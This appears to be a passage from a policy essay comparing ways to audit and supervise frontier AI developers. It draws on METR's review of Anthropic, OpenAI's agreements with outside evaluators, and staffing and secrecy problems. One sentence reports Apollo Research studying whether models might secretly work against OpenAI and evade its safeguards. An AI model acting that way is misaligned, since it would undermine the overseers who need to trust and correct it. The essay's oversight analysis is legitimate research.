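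METR could tell the public that Anthropic had withheld important evidence, but it could not publish that evidence. It had no power to make Anthropic correct the August report, slow its research or give METR the same access next time. Publicity was its only sanction, and it may have had some effect. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, although it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it also had to worry about what it told investors.

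The reviews were slow by the standards of AI. METR's October verdict described the risk in July, and by October Anthropic had a newer model. METR mostly assessed Anthropic's arguments, so its reviews don't show how often an auditor would catch a forged test result. Neither of the autumn reviews covered biological weapons, the subject of the skipped test.

METR refuses money from AI laboratories but accepts free use of their models for testing, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. A Substack writer alleged in September that METR was not independent because it receives money from philanthropic groups linked to an investor in Anthropic. Protos had not verified the claim, and METR's later findings were unflattering to Anthropic. Still, a public inspectorate with its own budget would not face such questions about donors.

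### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Sam Altman of OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Depending on the evaluation, evaluators can use unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised.

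Under the publishing terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain what this leaves uncertain.

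If an engineer told Apollo that nobody ran a promised test, Apollo could look for the missing log and publish what it found. If the log was ambiguous and OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's account, the public would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. An inspectorate could pass the engineer's account to a prosecutor, who could question the engineer under oath.

More outside auditors are likely to start work soon. On 3 December the White House met Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, which had signed a voluntary accord in September. The companies pledged to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The companies can sign a contract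 with an auditor in the four weeks before the end of the year, but a level 2 audit of a large company takes longer.

### Scarce experts and valuable secrets

All of these designs need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people can earn far more at a developer. Wills argues that governments can offer work in the public interest and the authority to make important decisions, even if they can't match the salaries. This will attract some good people, though perhaps not enough. Private auditors can pay more, but they recruit from the same small group, so hiring these firms does not increase the number of experts.

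The small number of developers makes staffing more manageable. Placing a six-person team, the size of Apollo's, in each of five companies would take 30 people, fewer than the 38 that the EU's AI Office has been adding. But Apollo's team is studying only one kind of risk. If each company also needed teams of six for cyberattacks, biological weapons and security against theft, the total would be 120.

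A requirement to test AI models can have little effect if the testing body is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework in which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute pointed out that the rule's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. It also noted that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run system could be faster to set up than a new industry of private assessors.

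Audits give more people access to a developer's secrets, which makes the secrets harder to protect. Wills acknowledges that supervisors would become a target for hackers, and a stolen model could do more damage than the faults an auditor was hired to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could also summarise documents that auditors should not read in full, although the auditors would need to know that the summary had left out nothing important.

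Giving examiners close access to a company's material while making few copies of it is probably the best compromise. This is a reason to prefer examiners who work inside the company to an office that collects files. It would not solve the problem METR encountered in November, when the public could not see the evidence available to the auditor. A second examiner, from a public body, could read the same material and say whether the auditor's conclusion was sound.

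### Who decides what is safe enough

Auditors can check a financial account against established rules, but few comparable rules exist for AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously difficult to build tests that measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks who would decide whether a risk assessment was good enough, and doubts that a rule could stop a determined company from gaming it. He cites as a warning that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another for its own use. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project in September was also about two frameworks. An auditor who checked a company only against the document it had filed might rate it fully compliant for meeting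 the easier standard.

Unsettled standards are a good reason to limit what an examiner may punish, but examination is still useful. An examiner can establish as fact whether a test ran before a release. The test's quality is a matter of judgment, and a published disagreement between METR and Anthropic is more useful for assessing it than a certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors choose their own criteria instead of accepting those the company prefers, which would help with the problem of two frameworks.

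Examiners who rely more on judgment have more room to make arbitrary decisions. Wills accepts this as a real drawback of supervision and says it has to be managed through the design of the office and the choice of staff. Amodei's plan would require a defined procedure before the government could block a model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* would give companies a chance to correct factual errors before a report came out. Scotland's rules for judicial factors set short, fixed deadlines for such objections. A similar limit would protect AI developers from careless findings without letting them delay an urgent order for months.

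The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, has argued that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, should not become a regulator. Developers give the body access voluntarily, and the worry is that they would share less and argue more if the people testing their models could also punish them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had this problem when it brought enforcement lawyers on its visits to banks.

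This is a good argument against giving one team both jobs, but a weaker one against having a regulator at all. The institute could keep testing models while a separate inspectorate used its results to make the decisions. Developers might then become more guarded with the testers, but they can already withdraw voluntary access whenever a test becomes inconvenient. In the EU, a company that refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model risks a large fine.

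### Comparing the designs

The table gives a judgment of each design's effects if it were adopted as its sponsors proposed. Nobody has measured any of these effects for AI developers.

| Yardstick | Government supervisors | Private auditors | Licensed private regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct detected | Good, if staff can question employees and check records | Poor at level 1, better at level 2 | Varies with how strict the chosen regulator is |
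| Speed | Fast discovery, but officials may be slow to act | Depends on when the company commissions the audit | Fast if the regulator watches continuously |
| Deterrence | Strong, through delays and loss of a licence | Weak unless buyers, insurers or prosecutors respond | Strong if a developer cannot operate without approval |
| Correction before harm | Good | Only if the company agrees | Good if approval is compulsory |
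| Cost | High for the government, with a risk of needless delays | Low for the government, with a risk of false reassurance | Moderate, since the government must still watch the regulators |

Private auditors depend most on a court or prosecutor, just as the audits in Brazil and Gujarat depended on officials who could impose serious penalties. An AI auditor who finds that a developer lied about a test can report it, but in California only the attorney general can seek a penalty. Because that penalty is limited to $1 million, the report itself might hurt the developer more. METR was in a weaker position at Anthropic, because it was there at the company's invitation, which the company could withdraw.

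California's verification organisations will have the same weakness while the scheme stays voluntary. A verifier can refuse approval, but the developer can carry on without it. Under Hadfield and Clark's version, a developer that carried on after losing its regulator's approval would be breaking the law, though the regulator would still need the government to enforce that law.

Wills's supervisors and the officials in Amodei's plan could act without going to court first, and the developer could then challenge the decision. They would need a court only to enforce an order that a developer had disobeyed or to punish a crime such as forging test logs. Courts would mainly protect developers from unreasonable officials. These are therefore the only two designs that could reliably keep an untested model off the market, but they also give officials the most power to delay a safe one.

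Amodei's plan is stronger on detection than Wills's because evaluators would be inside the company every day and would not have to know in advance which documents to request. Their daily presence also makes the plan more exposed to capture. The government could reduce that risk by choosing and paying the evaluators and moving them between companies, although they would need time to learn how each new developer works.
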